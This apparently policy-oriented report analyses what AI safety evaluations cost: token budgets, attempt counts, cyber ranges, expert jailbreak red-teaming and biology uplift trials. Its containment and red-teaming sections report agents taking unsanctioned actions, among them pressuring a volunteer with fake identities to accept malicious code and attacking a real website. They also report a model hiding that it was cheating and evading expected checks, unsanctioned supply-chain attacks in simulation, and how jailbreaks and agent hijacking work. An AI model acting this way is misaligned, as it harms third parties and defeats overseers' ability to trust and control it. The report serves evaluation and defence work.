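A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts sounds harmless, but the attempts may be so cheap that an attacker can simply keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that takes this into account:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

In one of Irregular's tests, a model exploited a badly used encryption scheme in 1.7% of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. In a harder test, the model succeeded in about 4% of attempts at $40.18 each, or $965 per success, which many criminals could afford.

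Cost per success usually follows a U-shaped curve as the budget grows. With a tiny budget, almost every attempt fails, so the few successes are expensive. A larger budget lets more attempts finish, which brings the cost down. It rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. These invented figures show the pattern:

| Token cap | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success |
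|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | $0.50 | $100 |
| 5 million | 5% | $2 | $40 |
| 20 million | 20% | $6 | $30 |
| 50 million | 30% | $12 | $40 |
| 100 million | 33% | $20 | $61 |

AISI suggests setting the budget at the bottom of the curve, which here is 20 million tokens. A criminal who wants cheap break-ins at many companies would choose the same budget, so it is a sensible one for estimating that threat. But an evaluator that stopped there would report a success rate of 20%, when the model can reach 33%. A state trying to enter one particular network may care much more about the higher rate than about an extra $14 per attempt.

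Irregular also warns that cost is a poor guide when a failed attack would alert the defenders or have serious political consequences. An attacker in that position needs a high chance of success in very few attempts. Prices fall over time, so evaluators should publish token counts along with costs.

### The minimum informative budget

To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator needs a computing budget large enough that increasing it wouldn't let the model solve harder tasks. AISI calls this a "minimum informative budget" and is still working out how to define it.

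McFadyen and colleagues used a simple check for whether a model's score was still rising:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀(2).

The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at that rate. The researchers considered the remaining growth weak if it was below one point. If a model scored 28% with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the projected gain would be 6.6 points, so 50 million tokens would not be enough.

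By this measure, all ten models studied on AISI's main set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Neither budget was large enough to show the limit of what most of these models could do.

The check needs a lot of data. AISI's set has 71 tasks, and five attempts at each make 355 attempts per model. Two late successes out of 355 would push the growth above one point. A small evaluator could easily mistake luck for continued improvement, or miss real improvement because it made too few attempts.

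To save money, an evaluator could extrapolate from tests with small token budgets to estimate average performance across many tasks, although *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that gains may shrink at large budgets. Extrapolation won't work for a single long task such as The Last Ones, where a model may have no complete successes until the budget reaches 30 million tokens.

When an evaluator can't afford to reach the plateau, it should publish the score at several budgets and the amount it spent on each unsolved task. As Irregular points out, a task that a model failed after $10,000 of tokens is very different from one that the testers abandoned after $2.

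### How many attempts are enough?

Models behave differently each time, so a failed attempt may just be bad luck. If a model's true success rate is p, its chance of failing n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is about 3 ÷ n. The table applies it to AISI's 71 hacking tasks, at $10 per attempt:

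| Failed attempts at a task | Highest plausible success rate | Cost per task | Cost of this many attempts at all 71 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $50 | $3,550 |
| 10 | 26% | $100 | $7,100 |
| 30 | 10% | $300 | $21,300 |
| 100 | 3% | $1,000 | $71,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $3,000 | $213,000 |

Testing 40 models a year with 100 attempts per task would cost $2.84m. That is about four times what the US center could spend on computing under its current appropriation, according to the Institute for Progress's formula. An evaluator that only wants to know which tasks a model can do could make ten attempts at each task, then 90 more at only those the model hasn't solved. If the model solves 60 of the 71 tasks in the first ten attempts, this costs $17,000 per model instead of $71,000.

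The attempts also have to be independent. If a network is broken or the instructions contain a mistake, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and more attempts will make the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. Before using a new task, testers should check that a person or another model can complete it.

Shorter agentic tasks cost less, but the total can still be large. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on a shared set of benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. In a review of evaluation costs, Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

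Even if researchers compressed the tests by the factor of 2 to 3.5 given in section 4, the eight repeats would cost $91,000 to $160,000. Agentic tests are hard to compress partly because the suites are already small. AISI's 71 tasks leave much less to remove than a benchmark with 14,000 questions. Each result is also noisy, so an evaluator that removes tasks may need more attempts at the rest, and each attempt would take as long as before.

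Repeating a test will become more expensive as evaluators use longer tasks. In MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At $1.20 per million tokens, 100 attempts of that length at a single task would cost $120,000.

### Cyber ranges and Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent attacks over many steps. AISI had two in spring 2026, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Both modeled small, undefended company networks that the attacker had already entered.

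AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results show that both models could carry out the whole attack, but ten attempts are too few to rank them. The 95% confidence intervals for the success rate on The Last Ones are 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5.

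AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last attempt.

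A dozen attempts were enough here because the difference was so large. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, so its true success rate on this range is at least 78% at 95% confidence. Every attempt was on the same network, so this figure isn't an estimate of the share of similar company networks it would break into. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured only their ability.

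### The costs that token prices leave out

The Zero Energy range cost far more to build than to run. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If four people worked on the range full-time at the Institute for Progress's staff rate, building it cost about $580,000, while twelve attempts at $50 each would cost $600.

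AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to go unsolved for some time. It can still use the range to find out when other developers' models and open-weight models catch up. But it will need another range to distinguish between models that always solve this one, so an evaluator with a cyber program should budget for new environments every year.

Reading what the agents did can cost more than running them. Testers need to know whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or hit a software fault. They also have to check that the model didn't succeed by cheating. If an attempt produces 1 million tokens of new text, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to finish. At about $175 an hour, that is almost $9,000 of staff time for an attempt that might have cost $110 in tokens.

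People can't read every transcript at that price. In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to look at closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. An evaluator could use software to search all its transcripts, then have people read the successes, near misses and a random sample of the failures.

### Keeping the agents contained

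A model that can attack a realistic network may also attack a real one. In the AISI incident described in section 3, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during tests of two cyber ranges, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

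The agents used the internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, so they had not broken out of a sealed system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some attempts, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits, but this doesn't explain all the behavior.

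Irregular had a similar failure. OpenAI reported that someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, and that a model then attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. Irregular paused those tests.

AISI published its incident report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed the tests and their environments. On October 1 it announced that it could resume most evaluations, though some security work remained.

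That was about nine weeks after AISI discovered the incident. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber, while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold.

Tighter containment can also make a test less sensitive. An agent without internet access may fail because it can't download a tool that any real attacker would have. Testers can reduce this problem by copying common tools into the closed network, but somebody has to choose, check and update them.

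Several AISI teams worked on the security changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. An evaluator with about 22 staff, roughly the number the US center's appropriation pays for, would probably have had to stop much of its other testing to do the same work.

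## What does expert red-teaming add for the staff time it takes?

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards before it ran the Zero Energy tests described in section 5. The results therefore apply to the public versions only if someone can get past those safeguards. A red team tries to get past them and records how much work it takes.

### From access to report

Red-teamers first need permission, because attacking safeguards usually breaks a company's terms of service. The US center's agreements with leading developers waive those terms, according to NIST. The team then picks requests that the safeguards should block, and subject experts write down what a harmful answer to each would contain.

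AISI mostly looks for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on many different forbidden requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, distinguishes this from getting a model to say one toxic thing. A serious attacker needs help many times. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was more concerned about an attacker who could get repeated, tailored help than about one bad answer on biology.

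Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, so testers check whether its answers are still good. They then send the developer enough detail to reproduce the attack. The developer tries to fix the weakness, and if there is time, the testers attack the new version.

Software can send thousands of prompts, but someone has to read the replies and decide what to try next. Few people do this well, and they improve with practice on the same company's products. OpenAI said that the private red teams it uses for multiple launches build up their knowledge over time.

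### How long it took to break recent models

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best-known measure of the effort needed to break safeguards. AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system required a new attack and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

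More recent published figures cover cyber. The Decoder reported AISI's result for GPT-5.5, and SC Media reported two outside teams' results for the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Safeguards tested | Tester | Expert effort | What the tester achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, biology | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, already public |
| Later system, biology | AISI | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, new |
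| GPT-5.5, cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, early version, cyber | Trajectory Labs | 5 days | Exploited one browser flaw |
| Fable 5, launch version, cyber | AISI | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions |
| Fable 5, launch version, cyber | AISI | About 2 days | Extended it to multi-step tasks |
| GPT-5.6, cyber | AISI | Often a few hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

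The testers had different access, so the table isn't a ranking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live reports of what its filters had flagged. Real attackers have none of this, so they would probably need longer than AISI's testers did.

Protection is also very uneven. AISI found that biological misuse was one of the best-defended areas, and that the same model could be much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI concluded that robustness depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defenses.

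The US center's Automated Red-Teaming system searches for attacks by computer and measures how much optimization a successful one takes. The attacks attempt agent hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent work against its user. NIST says the system found strong attacks against leading models and showed that Chinese models were much more vulnerable. These results can't be converted into expert hours, but the center can repeat the same search on every new model, which is hard to do with people.

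### Why hours are more useful than a pass or fail

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would give the same result each time. By section 2's formula, a result that everyone can predict is worth nothing. The time it takes to find a jailbreak still varies, and it helps officials judge who could break the safeguards. Almost anyone can spend 10 minutes applying a published technique, but a new attack that takes seven hours to develop needs an expert.

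The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards can also help a government plan. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. If the number of hours falls, defenders probably have less time.

But a figure from one search is very imprecise. If the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour of work and one search succeeds after seven hours, the average search time could be anywhere from about 2 to 277 hours, at 95% confidence. AISI's 40-fold difference is more convincing than this range suggests, because a known attack worked on the earlier system, while the later one required a new attack.

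The figure also covers only the first discovery of a technique. If the person who spends seven hours finding it then posts it online, everyone else may need only 10 minutes to use it.

An evaluator should also report what the jailbreak allows people to do. The industry has no agreed way to rate this, as Anthropic noted when it published a proposal. The scheme, outlined in Anthropic's June post about restoring access to Fable, has four criteria:

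- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The bypass that led to the June export controls would score low on the first of these if Anthropic is right that weaker models could find the same flaws. A jailbreak that took two days to develop could be much more serious than one that took two minutes.

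### What one exercise costs

At the all-in staff rate of $350,000 a year, and assuming 2,000 paid hours, an hour of a specialist's time costs $175. The seven-hour biological jailbreak therefore cost about $1,225 to find. A whole exercise costs far more, because the team doesn't know in advance how long the search will take and has other work to do before and after it. A plausible exercise on one model in one domain might look like this, with 40-hour weeks:

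| Stage | Staff | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose requests, write marking criteria, set up access | 2 people, 1 week | 80 | $14,000 |
| Attack the safeguards | 4 people, 2 weeks | 320 | $56,000 |
| Check whether the answers are accurate and useful | 1 subject expert, 1 week | 40 | $7,000 |
| Write the report and help the developer reproduce the attacks | 2 people, 1 week | 80 | $14,000 |
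| Attack the repaired version | 2 people, 1 week | 80 | $14,000 |
| Total | | 600 | $105,000 |

The staffing is assumed because AISI doesn't publish a breakdown. The two weeks of attacks are consistent with AISI's early report that full red-teaming could take several weeks. The cost excludes computing, secure rooms and time spent building tools. It rises to about $131,000 if leave and training reduce each person's working year to 1,600 hours.

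Expert red-teaming of 40 models a year would cost $4.2m and occupy 12 people full-time. That is more than half the staff the US center can afford, so the center has to be selective.

### When depth is worth more than breadth

Red-teaming is most valuable when only the safeguards separate the public from a dangerous ability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but when Fable's filters detect a cyber request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. As a result, Fable's cyber scores are about the same as Opus 4.8's, according to Anthropic's system card. A screening suite run on Fable would make it look like a weaker model, so the evaluator needs a red team to find out how hard it is to reach the stronger model.

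Red-teaming a weak model's safeguards wastes specialists' time, because the model could do little harm without them. It is also a poor use of their time on most open-weight models, because the evaluator already knows that users can easily remove the safeguards.

A fixed set of requests is cheaper than expert red-teaming and works well for comparing versions. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, used one to test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's system card for Astra. But NIST warns that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

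Expert red-teaming is also more useful before launch. OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after each one in response to the findings. An evaluator that gets the model only after launch can still report problems, but people are already using the product. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government testers early versions of its safeguards, and their findings had led to changes.

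Even a small improvement in safeguards before release can justify the price of expert red-teaming. In section 2's worked example, a $105,000 exercise (about £79,000) would pay for itself if the resulting fixes raised the share of harm that safeguards remove from 80% to 80.2%.

Experts are also useful when nobody yet knows what to test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card credits AISI with findings about the model's conduct as well as its safeguards. AISI gave the model machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, the model often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out of its summary for the user. In some cases it also appeared to take steps to avoid checks it expected.

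In a related test, AISI found that automated monitors that saw only the model's actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning. Companies can use this finding to decide what their monitors should read, and testing the model against a list of forbidden requests would not have produced it.

In September AISI reported another failure of this kind. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

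### What a clean result proves

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said internal and external testers had found no universal jailbreak. CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not say whether they had found partial ones. AISI had developed its jailbreak for single questions within hours. Three weeks after launch, Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if AISI's technique worked on too few kinds of task for Anthropic to call it universal. A minister's impression of the product would depend heavily on which account they heard.

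The Astra system card reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, while OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits. OpenAI then worked to block those jailbreaks. Its staff could see the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, which probably made the search easier. If OpenAI had published only the outside teams' results, Astra would have looked safer than it was.

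The card's account of jailbreak testing for Astra mentions no government tester. This may be partly because AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests when the model came out. AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better safeguards and how much from a change of testers. OpenAI's other tests do suggest that the model itself became harder to break.

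An evaluator can at least calculate how little a clean result rules out. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, and T hours of work find nothing, then at 95% confidence

average time needed to find a jailbreak > T ÷ 3.

A 40-hour search that finds no successful attack shows only that the average time to find one is probably above 13 hours. The 320 hours of attacks in the example above would raise that lower bound to about 107 hours, or $18,700 of expert time, which many criminal groups could afford. The formula also applies only to attackers whose skills and access are similar to the testers', so it doesn't cover someone who knows a technique the testers never thought of.

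### Do the fixes last?

Developers usually fix the attack that the testers reported, but a different attack may still work. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. The Decoder reported that AISI couldn't confirm that the final fix for GPT-5.5 worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

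Some evidence suggests that fixes can block more than one attack. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier models and systematic variations on them, and none led to a successful exploit on its benchmark. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and it still found new techniques that worked.

A broad fix can also block harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Widening this margin obstructs more legitimate programmers and security researchers, so a red team that retests a fix should also check how many harmless requests it blocks.

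### Fixed budgets, repeat exercises and automation

An evaluator can make its results easier to compare by fixing the effort in advance. It might give every leading model 320 hours of attacks by four people with the same access, then publish those conditions with the result. If the team succeeds early, it can use the remaining hours to look for a different jailbreak. Jailbreaks that each rely on a new idea are better evidence of a deep problem than five variations on the same trick.

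Repeating the exercise with separate teams also makes the estimate more precise. If three teams each needed seven hours, the plausible range for the average would be about 3 to 34 hours, compared with 2 to 277 hours for one team. But the attack stage would take three times as much staff time, and teams that learned from the same colleagues may all miss the same weakness.

Public competitions bring in a wider range of attackers. In one that NIST described, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, or about 19,000 per model, which is more than any government team could make by hand. Competitions work well for testing released products, but companies are unlikely to let hundreds of strangers attack an unreleased model or see how its filters work.

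Automation saves staff time but can require a lot of computing. In February AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for automated attacks on GPT-5.6. With the best attack, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them.

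At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search would have cost over $1m, about ten times as much as the human exercise above and more than the US center's annual computing budget. A small evaluator can't match this, and it doesn't need to if the developer shares its results. It could instead rerun a sample of the company's attacks to check the reported figures, and reserve its specialists for finding attacks that the company's software missed. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, despite OpenAI's automated testing.

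## When is a human uplift study worth its price?

Red-teamers can measure how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model, but only an uplift study, which compares people with and without the model, can show whether that help makes anyone more capable.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

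### How the trial worked

The researchers wanted the volunteers to represent novices, so they accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI models.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the comparison group. If the volunteers had chosen their own groups, the keenest might have picked AI, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the models from that of enthusiasm.

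People in the comparison group could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but they couldn't post questions or send email. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps someone who already has internet access, as any attacker does.

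The volunteers worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and let them try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Two couriers with no other role in the analysis collected the samples under coded names and mixed those from the two groups together. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't pick a more flattering one afterwards. In the main analysis, they counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out could have made one group look better just because more of its weaker members had quit.

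### What happened in the laboratory

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the AI group 69% grew the cells, against 55% in the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This is weaker evidence, because they chose the analysis after low success rates had made the planned one uninformative.

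An evaluator looking only at the models' test scores would probably have expected a bigger effect. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an essay for METR (2026) by one of the trial's organizers. But a test of the model alone can't show whether a novice will ask a useful question or notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

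*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement, and a study may find that AI makes no difference or makes people perform worse.

### Studies that stop at a written plan

Most uplift studies never enter a laboratory. Participants write a plan or answer questions, and experts mark the results.

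In a 2024 exercise by the research organization RAND, 36 experts, students and novices planned biological attacks with or without AI. People who used one model scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, and people who used another scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The AI users had the public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the exercise partly measured the models' safeguards.

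OpenAI's trial the same year tested 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Their accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with AI on a 10-point scale, and the students' were 0.25 points higher. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

Later company trials found larger effects. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that PhD-level experts did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. Its 2026 Mythos Preview card reported a trial of 33 PhD-level biologists, whose plans for a catastrophic biological scenario earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% without it. That difference was statistically significant, but the judges considered none of the plans fully viable.

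AI also helps novices with written tasks. AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI reported this result in one sentence and did not say how many people took part or how long they worked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%, with 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

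### Why the plans and the laboratory disagree

The gap is smaller than it looks. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate does. A rise from 5% to 17% multiplies the odds by about four but the success rate by only 3.4. If 20% of AISI's comparison group had written a feasible procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had done so, which is 2.7 times the success rate. Active Site's pooled estimate is consistent with an effect as large as 2.62 times, so the two results may be compatible.

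Models are also well suited to written tasks. A novice can hand in a good plan without understanding it, but carrying it out requires at least some understanding.

Many people concluded from Active Site's result that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing the work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published in November by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that bad advice was also to blame. The reanalysis covers the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before doing any assembly, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces and method, which a model should be able to do on a computer.

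The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

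Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Active Site's result is therefore weak evidence about what novices could do with current models.

AISI has hinted at a stronger effect in its own laboratory studies. It says novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding could arise because motivated people use the model more and also work harder. In Active Site's trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

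Researchers at the University of Virginia plan to test whether laboratory procedures that score well on paper also work in practice. According to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, about 150 students will write or troubleshoot procedures with either AI or a web search. A contractor will then score the procedures and try them out with safe organisms, without knowing which group wrote each procedure. The study won't show whether the students could have carried out the procedures themselves.

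### What a study costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to the METR essay, and occupied four people for more than a year. The cost equals 19% of the US center's annual appropriation but about 2% of AISI's funding. It is comparable to the cost of creating a leading biology benchmark. The essay estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, another benchmark, cost $2.9 million.

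AISI and the AI companies do not appear to have published what their trials cost. The University of Virginia's $3.4 million grant also pays for research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, so the trial itself costs less than that.

A written study should be much cheaper. Suppose 118 novices each work for two days at $30 an hour, two experts each spend two hours marking every plan, and two staff members spend four months running the study. At the staff rates in the earlier sections, the total would be about $370,000:

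- $57,000 for the volunteers
- $83,000 for the markers
- $233,000 for the staff

According to the essay, a shortage of people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money. Four staff would be almost a fifth of the roughly 22 that the US center can afford.

### How many volunteers are enough?

Before recruiting anyone, researchers choose the smallest effect they want to be able to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that the study has an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is then about

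7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. The table also shows what each study would cost at Active Site's average of about $12,400 per volunteer:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group | Total people | Cost at Active Site's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
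| 5% | 25% | 46 | 92 | $1.1 million |
| 10% | 30% | 59 | 118 | $1.5 million |
| 10% | 20% | 196 | 392 | $4.9 million |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 864 | $10.7 million |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 | 4,632 | $57 million |
| 10% | 12% | 3,838 | 7,676 | $95 million |

Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so the larger studies would cost less than this figure, but still far more than a small evaluator could afford. Detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes more than three times as many people as detecting one of 20, because the sample size formula divides by the square of the difference.

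Effects are even harder to detect when success is rare. A model that raised novices' success rate from 1% to 2% would double the number of successful attackers, but researchers would need more than 4,600 volunteers to have a good chance of detecting the increase. A laboratory trial of a realistic size therefore can't rule out such an effect.

Active Site had this problem even though it planned carefully. It assumed that 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would give it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if AI had doubled those odds, the most likely result was that the trial would detect no effect, and it detected none.

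Experts were also too optimistic about the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 forecasters, taken before the results came out. The median virologist expected 30% of people without AI to complete the core tasks, more than four times the true rate. An evaluator should base its sample size on a pilot with a few dozen novices, which would give a better estimate of the task's difficulty than asking specialists.

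A moderately difficult task also makes a trial cheaper. If 20% of people can do it without AI, detecting a rise to 40% with AI takes only about 79 people per group. Researchers can also record how far each person gets, as Active Site did, to get some information about people who fail.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, goes further and argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. It recommends a rich description of how AI changes the way people work. That is good advice for finding out why a model helps or doesn't, and the reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts is a good example. But a small study can't show that a model doesn't help, because even if five people try a task with AI and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

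### Is the model out of date before the study ends?

The most common objection to uplift studies is that they are too slow. Active Site's trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the results came out almost six months later. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, according to METR. The researchers gave participants two newer models partway through, so the models being tested changed. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this.

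The objection is right that a long trial can't inform the decision on whether to release the model it tests, but governments can use the result for other decisions.

A human uplift study can be used to calibrate cheaper tests. Suppose researchers give three models to different groups of novices. The models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a screening suite, and they raise the novices' success rate by 1, 4 and 20 percentage points, respectively. An evaluator could then treat a score somewhere between 60% and 80% as the point where a new model needs stronger safeguards. Checking whether the next model exceeds that score would take a few days.

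The calibration would be rough. With 59 people per group, a measured rise from 10% to 30% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the real uplift could be from 6 to 34 points. A trial that tests only one model also gives the evaluator only one point on the curve.

Calibration also stops being useful when the cheap test becomes too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still distinguish between the newest models. An evaluator should calibrate the difficult questions, because the easy ones will be useless by the time the trial ends.

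Trials can also share a comparison group. Testing three models in separate trials, each able to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, would need 354 people in total. Testing them side by side with one comparison group would need 236. Each model needs fresh recruits, because someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory is no longer a novice. The METR essay proposes a new round of trials about every six months, or even a continuous trial that recruits people as new models come out.

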